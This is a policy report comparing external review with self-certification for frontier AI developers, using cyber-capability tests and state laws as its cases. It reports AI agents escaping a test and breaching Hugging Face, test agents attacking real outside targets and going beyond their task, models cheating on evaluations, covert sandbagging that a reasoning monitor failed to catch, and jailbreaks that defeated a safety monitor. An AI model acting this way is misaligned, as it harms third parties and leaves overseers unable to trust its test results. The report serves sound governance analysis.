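# External review and self-certification of AI governance programmes

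## What is proposed, and the terms it depends on

Under the proposal, the law would require frontier developers whose models have autonomous cyber capability to run a governance programme and have independent outsiders review it. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Autonomous cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems over many steps without human direction. A governance programme is the set of rules, people, controls and records a company uses to manage a risk. The main alternative is self-certification, in which the company itself formally states, often over an executive's signature, that its programme meets the requirement.

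No single author makes the proposal in that form, and its parts appeared separately in 2026. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Beier and MacCarthy (2026), makes the fullest case for compulsory outside review. They want approved independent agencies to audit frontier models against standards written by a neutral technical body, with criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Cybersecurity is one of the three risks they name, but the duty would cover every frontier model, whatever its cyber capabilities, and their model is borrowed from finance and accounting. The cyber trigger appears in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which suggests that officials publish the capabilities, including automated cyber capability, that set off a federal review. The privacy law element comes from *Voluntary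 Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) by BBB National Programs, an American self-regulation body. It lists privacy frameworks among the structures that operate between voluntary conduct and formal enforcement, and uses them to argue for independent self-regulation rather than a statute.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require yearly audits, and OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prefers accredited private verifiers working under government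 supervision. Illinois has already enacted a yearly audit requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support from both parties in Congress for compulsory risk frameworks, though divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### What a governance programme contains

A full programme has written rules, named people responsible for them, risk assessments, controls, monitoring, a way of handling incidents, and records of all this. The part outsiders usually see is the safety framework, the document in which a developer states its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

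OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the framework's main provisions in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, it describes how severe harm could occur and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then be in place during development. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves the descriptions of how harm could occur.

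The framework supplies rules, a responsible group, a method of assessment and a list of controls, but it cannot show whether staff followed it. Readers cannot learn from it which tests the company ran on the version it released, or who overruled whom. Published frameworks also differ in their commitments. All twelve that METR compared contain some provision on accountability, but only seven commit the developer to testing that does not underestimate what the model can do.

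### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) says people use auditing, evaluation and assurance so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. In this report, external review means an examination of the governance programme by a person or body outside the company (the reviewer), ending in a reported conclusion. Two of the six checks below are external reviews in this sense, and government examination can be a third if officials look at the programme as well as the model.

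| Check | Who speaks | Who is liable | What evidence the speaker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The company | The company, if consumer-protection law reaches the promise | Possibly none |
| Published framework | The company | The company, where a statute requires publication | Its own records, which readers cannot see |
| Signed self-certification | A named executive, for the company | The company, and the signatory if the law says so | Whatever the signatory asks colleagues to produce |
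| Review by an outsider the company hires | The reviewer | The company for what it discloses; the reviewer mainly under its contract | What the company agrees to show |
| Review by an outsider the company does not choose | The reviewer, usually to an authority as well | The company, and the reviewer, who may lose its accreditation | What the law entitles the reviewer to see |
| Examination by a government body | The government | The company, if it withholds or misleads | What officials can compel and understand |

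The White House accord of September 2026 belongs in the first row because it is a promise to undergo the fourth check. Six companies undertook to keep internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document imposes no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* replies that a public promise can still be enforced, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, could punish a company that breaks it.

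California's SB 53 makes publishing a framework a legal duty. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A materially false statement about compliance can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This comes close to self-certification, but the law does not require an executive to sign anything.

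The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, gives the best description of the hired outsider. In its "confirmatory" assessments, an outsider examines how the developer carried out its tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In that account, the developer hires the assessor and decides the timing and depth of the assessment. The fifth check is harder to find in a pure form. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the reviewers of the largest developers, but those developers would still hire their own reviewers. ARI goes further by having private verifiers carry out examinations that the government directs.

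A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release. He believes private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* favours compulsory vetting but puts the budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. The table ranks forms of review by independence and legal force, and those ranked higher may be less competent. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, similarly argues that every type of assessment involves a trade-off between access and credibility.

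### Reviewing a programme, evaluating a model, licensing a release

A model evaluation tests what a model can or will do. A programme review examines how the company is run. A release licence is a government's permission to put a model into use. Public debate often confuses the three, partly because "evaluation" has a broad meaning. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) applies the word to tests of capability, tests for bad behaviour and assessments of a company's safety protocols.

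OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a model evaluation can work as intended while the developer's compliance with its own rules remains in dispute. The model triggered the company's own "High" rating for cybersecurity, but OpenAI deployed it without certain safeguards that, in some critics' view, the rating required. ARI's *After Mythos* treats the breach as an allegation and notes that a framework's wording can be ambiguous enough to let a company deploy first. More testing of the model would not have settled the dispute. A programme reviewer would have had to decide whether OpenAI kept its own rule, or report that the rule was too vague to tell. The law did not require a licence to release the model.

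A company can follow its framework to the letter even when the framework is too weak. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes how the FRONTIER Act separates checking compliance with a framework from judging whether the framework is adequate. Large developers would undergo yearly audits of whether they comply with their frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Judging adequacy is much harder than checking compliance, and a law that mentions only an "independent audit" does not specify which of the two it requires.

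Proposals also differ on whether licensing should depend on review. Beier and MacCarthy would make a government licence depend on the audit. Anthropic's draft keeps the two separate. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a release, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier regulation should target large developers rather than models or uses, since American law has regulated corporations for centuries, often with success. A more practical reason to examine the company is that a check at the moment of release comes too late for some harms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists harms that can precede any public release, including theft of the model, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems.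 A programme review cannot address capability that spreads beyond the developer, through openly released models or through rivals who copy a model's abilities from its outputs. ARI raises this objection to company-level schemes generally.

### The argument in five premises

1. Autonomous cyber capability can harm outsiders. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* takes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as its case, a model reportedly able to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The hospitals and power grids that depend on such software never agreed to the risk. Against this, Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. The premise rests on demonstrated ability and on smaller incidents, which is enough for a precautionary duty but leaves the size of the risk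 open.

2. The developer knows more about the risk than anyone else and has reasons to understate it. The first half is hardly in dispute. For the second, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points to companies that race to ship products and satisfy investors while also deciding whether their systems are safe. Anthropic's conduct with Mythos is an awkward example for this premise, because the company publicised the danger and held the model back from general release. An incentive to understate does not mean that every developer will.

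3. The developer's own certificate is therefore weak evidence. interface, a European policy think tank, compares reliance on internal assessment to letting developers write their own tests and then grade themselves. A certificate does add something to a bare internal assessment, namely a person or company that the law can punish for lying. How much it adds depends on the chance that someone discovers the lie.

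4. Outside review finds what the certificate hides. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) puts this cautiously: outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise the company lacks, but assessing AI systems remains an open problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test. His doubt concerns models, and a reviewer who asks whether staff completed a required assessment faces an easier question. But easy questions invite what Bogen calls "checkbox compliance", work that looks rigorous and misses the real risk.

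5. The duty can be enforced, as privacy law is said to show. Recent support comes from Britain, where the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, supervised ten AI developers. All ten made or promised improvements, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). That is evidence that a regulator can move these companies. It says little about private reviewers, since the government did the examining, and some of the improvements are still promises. Enforcement also needs settled terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), marking up one proposed federal framework, found that "severe risk" carried the evaluation and liability provisions without a definition.

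The first three premises support only distrust of the certificate. Someone could accept all three and conclude, as Gottheimer does, that the government should check for itself, or that the penalty for a false certificate should be higher. The case for external review depends on the fourth premise. To justify its cost, review must find enough problems that a certificate backed by penalties would have missed.

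### The opposing case

1. Review consumes scarce expertise. Few organisations can judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, and those that can will charge for it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently share the worry, because their bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market for reviewers every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry.

2. Scarcity causes delay. Amuse on X imagines three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for an appointment, in which case the shortage does the work of a ban. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. It bites hardest on licensing. A yearly programme review need not hold up any particular release, and both Gottheimer's bill and the Beier and MacCarthy plan let a developer proceed if the deadline passes without a decision.

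3. A clean report creates false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. *Against AI Half Measures* objects more broadly to treating audits and certifications as if they amounted to accountability. Opponents can also quote Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a California bill with yearly third-party audits in 2024 because it could give the public "a false sense of security". His complaint, as Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* records it, was that the bill ignored where and how a system was deployed. He was not rejecting audits as such. Self-certification can mislead the public too, though people are likely to lean harder on an outsider's word, so a mistaken review may do more damage than a mistaken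 certificate.

4. Fixed costs favour incumbents. A company with billions in revenue can absorb a review that would exhaust a new entrant, and the support of OpenAI for compulsory audits feeds the suspicion. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who is no opponent of audits, has warned of "regulatory moats" herself. How far the objection reaches depends on the threshold. The FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed reviewers for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, which describes the incumbents and hardly anyone else.

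Opponents conclude from these premises that the law should let companies choose their own checks and punish those that lie about them. Under Cato's version, each developer could pick an auditor, who would not need a government licence. If harm followed, the audit record would help courts distinguish recklessness from accident. Cato itself questions how long a voluntary arrangement like this can govern the industry.

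## Autonomous cyber capability as the legal trigger

A legal duty limited to developers of models with autonomous cyber capability requires a way to tell which models have it. The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In its simpler exercises, a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

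Each of those exercises tests a single skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes).

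| Model | Developer | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2 in an early report, 3 in a later one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Its first version completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The early GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder, and the later results for both models come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

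The simulated network is an easy target because nobody defends it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. AISI concludes that a model that gets all the way through can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access, but does not claim that such a model could defeat a well-defended one.

Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Performance on the network was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI also measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It caps those tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Even under that cap, its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5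 then beat the faster trend. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, which leaves little room to measure stronger models. A statute that names a particular test could be out of date within a year.

Tests can also overstate ability. A model may exploit a flaw in the exercise instead of solving it. AISI calls this cheating, and every model it checked for cheating attempted it. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A tester who reads only the final score would credit those models with skills they may not have.

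### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI assigns its two levels by judgement under its own Preparedness Framework, and no single score determines them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems (systems with strong protection against attack) and develop working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

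On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level, on 1 September, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

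The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and stepped in only for safety and to check results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that that browser build lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

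Irregular, an outside security company, was more guarded. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents, Irregular tested without public internet access, and the targets differed. The disagreement still shows how much the Critical level depends on the meaning of "hardened" and "many". The system card describes two hardened targets in detail, and a court would have no settled standard for deciding whether two is "many".

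### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. Only a small number of staff used it, according to CyberScoop.

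A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, before the breach, but the company failed to act on this and other warnings. It disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July (Fortune, 2026), 24 days after the first alert. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 60 days after the alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the attack only when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

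The isolation of the test environment and the handling of alerts both failed, and a third internal control was missing from the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes from the company's own retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The agents, however, were running with reduced safeguards. If that conclusion is right, OpenAI had an adequate control and did not apply it to the riskiest work. A programme reviewer could have found this gap without testing a model, by asking which safeguards covered internal research and who had to respond to an alert. METR later investigated the incident.

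AISI had its own incident within weeks. In a cyber test that began on 25 July, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI's later inquiry concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so no agent had to escape containment. AISI describes these choices as common practice, but they meant that preventing harm outside the test depended heavily on the agents keeping to the scope of their task.

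The AISI case complicates any law that requires more outside testing, because a test can cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. This is not a reason to keep testing inside the company, where the Hugging Face breach began. A law that requires tests of dangerous capability would need to set security rules for whoever runs them, and AISI published changes to its own arrangements in October.

### Four triggers applied to four models

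Legislators can base a law's coverage on training compute, company revenue, the developer's own finding that its model has crossed a threshold, or the result of an outside or government test. The table applies each trigger to two well-known models, the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing-based developer Moonshot AI. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model once its developer releases the parameters. Kimi K3 represents capable open-weight models from smaller firms.

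| Trigger | Mythos Preview under restricted access | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal research model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught only if the law counts unreleased models | Missed if training stayed below the line |
| Company revenue | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed if the firm's sales are too small |
| Developer's own finding | Caught if the law recognises Anthropic's thresholds | Caught, two days before release | Missed if the duty starts at deployment | Missed unless the firm tests and reports |
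| Outside or government test | Caught by AISI's simulated network | Caught there, but perhaps not by a test on hardened targets | Missed if testing happens only before release | Caught by a single completion, after launch |

With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether a model will cross the line. Tech Policy Press lists the drawbacks: a company can structure its training to stay below the threshold, more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and further training can cheaply add dangerous skills to a finished model. AISI's results show a related weakness. One version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated network in three of ten attempts and another in six of ten, but a regulator counting training operations could see them as the same model. Training compute also doesn't measure spending at the time of use, which raises these scores.

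Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, since accountants already audit company sales. It is also the only one of the four that reliably covers the internal research model, because the duty applies to the company and so includes all its work, released or not. Its weakness is that sales don't measure danger. A rich company with a harmless model has to pay for a review, which is tolerable for a governance programme because a reviewer can quickly confirm that there is little to review. The more serious error is that a very capable, dangerous model gets no review if its company has little income.

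A legal duty triggered by the developer's own finding starts late. A duty that began with the formal Critical designation would have given a reviewer two days before Astra's release, compared with 27 if it had begun when OpenAI could not rule out that level. There is a different gap for internal models, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets safeguards wait until deployment unless a model is Critical. The internal research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. If the research model also belonged at High, a law that copied the framework's deployment rule would not have covered it before the breach.

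An outside test measures the danger directly, but the tester needs access to the model. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer's bill applies before a model's first release and again before deployment after substantial changes, so a model that never leaves the company might never be tested. The current American arrangement has the same limit and is voluntary. Under a presidential order of June 2026, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press criticises officials for keeping the criteria secret, and a developer cannot plan for a legal duty without knowing what triggers it.

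A law would also have to specify whether restricted access counts as release, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected users but kept it from general release. It would have to specify, too, whether testers should measure a model with its safeguards on or off. AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. Those models could look much less capable if tested as the public receives them, and the trigger might never operate.

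Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The duty would apply to it if the rule required one completion, but not if it required three. Even under a one-completion rule, a regulator that relied on ten attempts could miss a similar model, because a model that succeeds one time in ten on average has about a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A fair test therefore needs many more runs, each of which can use up to 100 million tokens.

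Timing is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for any other kind. UK AISI and CAISI published their result on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed. Once weights are released, no regulator can recall the copies or monitor their use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a capability threshold that covers only the leading companies today will soon cover many more, including foreign firms that an American regulator may struggle to reach.

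### When the developer decides whether it is covered

Under self-classification, outsiders may examine a developer's work only if the developer itself finds that it has crossed the threshold. A company that tests badly, or too generously to itself, can therefore stay below the threshold and avoid the review that would reveal the poor testing. This is a worse weakness than that of ordinary self-certification, because a developer that places itself below the threshold issues no certificate that someone could later compare with the facts.

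A company can get this result without lying, simply by ending its tests early. Astra's first success against the browser took 29 hours, so a trial that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because more time or better tools might reveal more. Honest testers can also disagree about which version to test and how many attempts to allow. Not every published framework commits the developer to thorough testing, so a law that relies on the company's finding has to regulate how thoroughly the company tests.

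OpenAI also writes the threshold, so if a statute uses the term "Critical" from OpenAI's framework, the company can change the statute's reach by editing its own document. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, decided that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's launch.

Unlike products in other regulated industries, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs of this in Astra's written reasoning and found them in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. It therefore gave little weight to the low rates of bad behaviour it observed. Those tests concerned conduct, but a legal trigger based on capability is more exposed to a model that deliberately performs badly. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this by telling it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge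 and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

Astra underperformed because the testers told it to, so the result is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. It also showed enough cyber ability to earn the Critical rating. An outside examiner would face the same problem and might do worse with less access to the model's reasoning.

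A second tester can catch what the first one missed. OpenAI placed decoy systems next to difficult tasks to see whether models would attack them. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. But in a different simulation built by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, so the runs may not predict its behaviour in the real world. However, AISI points to earlier incidents in which other companies' models mistook real systems for simulated ones and then went beyond their task.

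OpenAI's conduct with Astra is the best evidence for self-classification. The company announced its suspicion before it was certain, paused internal work that fell short of its new security rules and delayed parts of the release. But no statute attached a burden to that finding. Once a Critical rating brings compulsory review, a company that reports one faces a review that a rival can avoid by running fewer tests. The developer's finding is therefore better used to intensify a review already under way than to start one. The law could use revenue to decide which companies need a programme, then use findings by the developer or an outside tester to decide how closely to review them. The scheme would need a separate rule to cover small companies whose models do well in government tests.

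### The objection that a cyber trigger is too narrow

A trigger based only on cyber capability would not cover models that could do severe harm in other ways. OpenAI rates Astra High for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A model with the same biological knowledge but poor hacking skills would not meet a cyber trigger. Gottheimer's bill avoids this gap by covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

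Supporters of a narrow trigger can reply that cyber capability is easier to prove than biological capability. A computer can usually verify whether an attack on a test system succeeded. Biological tests rely on substitutes for the dangerous act, because it would be unethical to let a model help make a weapon to see whether it works. The Astra system card shows how uncertain these substitutes are. Astra scored 63% on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. For several harder tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A developer contesting a legal finding based on such tests could challenge both the scoring and the thresholds.

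The reply works for a test like AISI's, where there is a record of whether a model completed it. It is much weaker for a trigger like OpenAI's Critical level, because people can disagree about what counts as "hardened". Ease of proof also justifies a narrow trigger only for choosing which companies to review, since the review itself can cover every serious risk the company manages. If Astra's hacking ability triggered the duty, for example, the review would still examine OpenAI's biological safeguards.

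That overlap holds for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together, but not for specialised ones. In October 2026, AISI published work on open-weight models that deal only with proteins. No test of hacking skill would flag such a model. A legislature that wants to cover these models also needs a biological trigger, and has to accept that developers will dispute it more often than the cyber one.

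## When self-certification can be trusted

Self-certification can work only if a company expects to lose more than it gains by lying. Suppose a company gains an amount G from a false certificate, authorities discover the lie with probability p, and the penalty is then F. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if p × F is larger than G. If authorities discover one false certificate in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. A certificate can also be wrong because the company never looked closely, and a penalty helps with that only if it prompts someone to look.

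A self-certification is informative when its claim is specific enough for evidence to contradict it, outsiders can check it later, a false statement is likely to be discovered, and a named person is accountable for it.

### The conditions applied to a claim about cyber safeguards

Developers already make such claims in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concludes that the company's cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not state what level of risk would prove that conclusion false.

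The evidence behind it is far more specific. An automated monitor reads users' conversations with the model and blocks dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model's responses that it should have caught. With OpenAI's permission, outside attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests) and found six complete ones. An executive could sign any of these figures, and a later test could show it was wrong. It is much harder to disprove a judgement that the figures are good enough.

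In August 2026, OpenAI made a claim better suited to self-certification when it announced that it monitored all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. A single unmonitored training run would contradict that claim. But how much a monitor covers is little evidence of how much it catches. OpenAI found in a test that a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors.

A numerical promise makes a breach easier to see. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the example of xAI, whose framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such commitments,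 but anyone can compare the two numbers. However, a company that expects outsiders to hold it to a number has a reason to choose an easy one.

To check a certification later, a reviewer needs access to the system that the company certified. OpenAI's permitted attackers tested the monitor with earlier models, and the company changed the monitor's configuration several times during the testing. OpenAI thinks a newer model would probably not change the results much, but a reviewer would need stored copies of the model, the monitor and the logs to confirm that. OpenAI keeps its full reasoning in an internal report and gives the public a summary because some of the details would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public cannot check the certification.

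Government testers at AISI had access to the model with the monitor switched on, and after about ten hours they had written a single-message jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts at each request, they obtained prohibited answers to about 78% of a set of requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had judged the remaining risk acceptable mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to discover. AISI's result weakened that reason, although its testers are more skilled than most attackers and OpenAI expected its account monitoring to catch many users who got through.

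The third condition is the hardest to meet, because failures of cyber safeguards tend to go unnoticed. An attacker who gets help from a model has no reason to report it, and the victim may see only an ordinary intrusion. In aviation, failures are at least visible. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, recalls that the American regulator let Boeing's own employees certify much of their work, and 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes before anyone confronted the problem. Discovering a failure in AI safeguards depends largely on insiders, incidents that somebody notices, and the company's own disclosures. Hugging Face, for example, noticed at least part of the July attack before OpenAI understood it.

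No single person is accountable for the GPT-5.3-Codex claim. The finding came from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's framework, that group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Requiring one of these people to sign the claim would give that person a reason to demand proof before the model is released. Legal advice that Mondaq published in January 2026 recommends making one executive responsible for compliance and the accuracy of reports, but it is not binding.

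### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the developer's own safety framework a legal obligation. The California law requires large frontier developers to cover ten subjects in the framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's internal use of its models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

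| Duty on a large developer under SB 53 | Timing | Who receives the information | Outside check that the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public | None |
| Publish a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | At or before release | The public | None, though the report must state how far outside evaluators were involved |
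| Summarise the risks of internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | The office reviews the report |
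| Follow the framework | At all times | Nobody | None, though the Attorney General can sue |

The Act requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it sets no minimum, so a developer that uses them very little can comply by saying so. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Governor Newsom had already vetoed an earlier bill that required yearly outside audits.

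*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) gives a more favourable account, in which the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. That power is more limited than this account suggests. State officials can read the reports and the Attorney General can go to court, but the Act does not require anyone to inspect a developer's records or repeat its tests. Officials can therefore verify a developer's claims, and will do so when they have a reason to suspect something.

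The Act does more to help insiders speak up. It bars developers from punishing employees who handle the most serious risks for telling the Attorney General that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and pass complaints to directors and officers at least quarterly. These rules make lies more likely to be exposed, but they do less to reveal honest mistakes that nobody inside the company has noticed.

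Incident reports will also miss a lot. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They also count if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face breach, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on the deception test.

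The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Honest companies need this protection, but it also helps companies with vague frameworks, because an executive who picks the convenient reading of an unclear rule can argue that the reading was reasonable.

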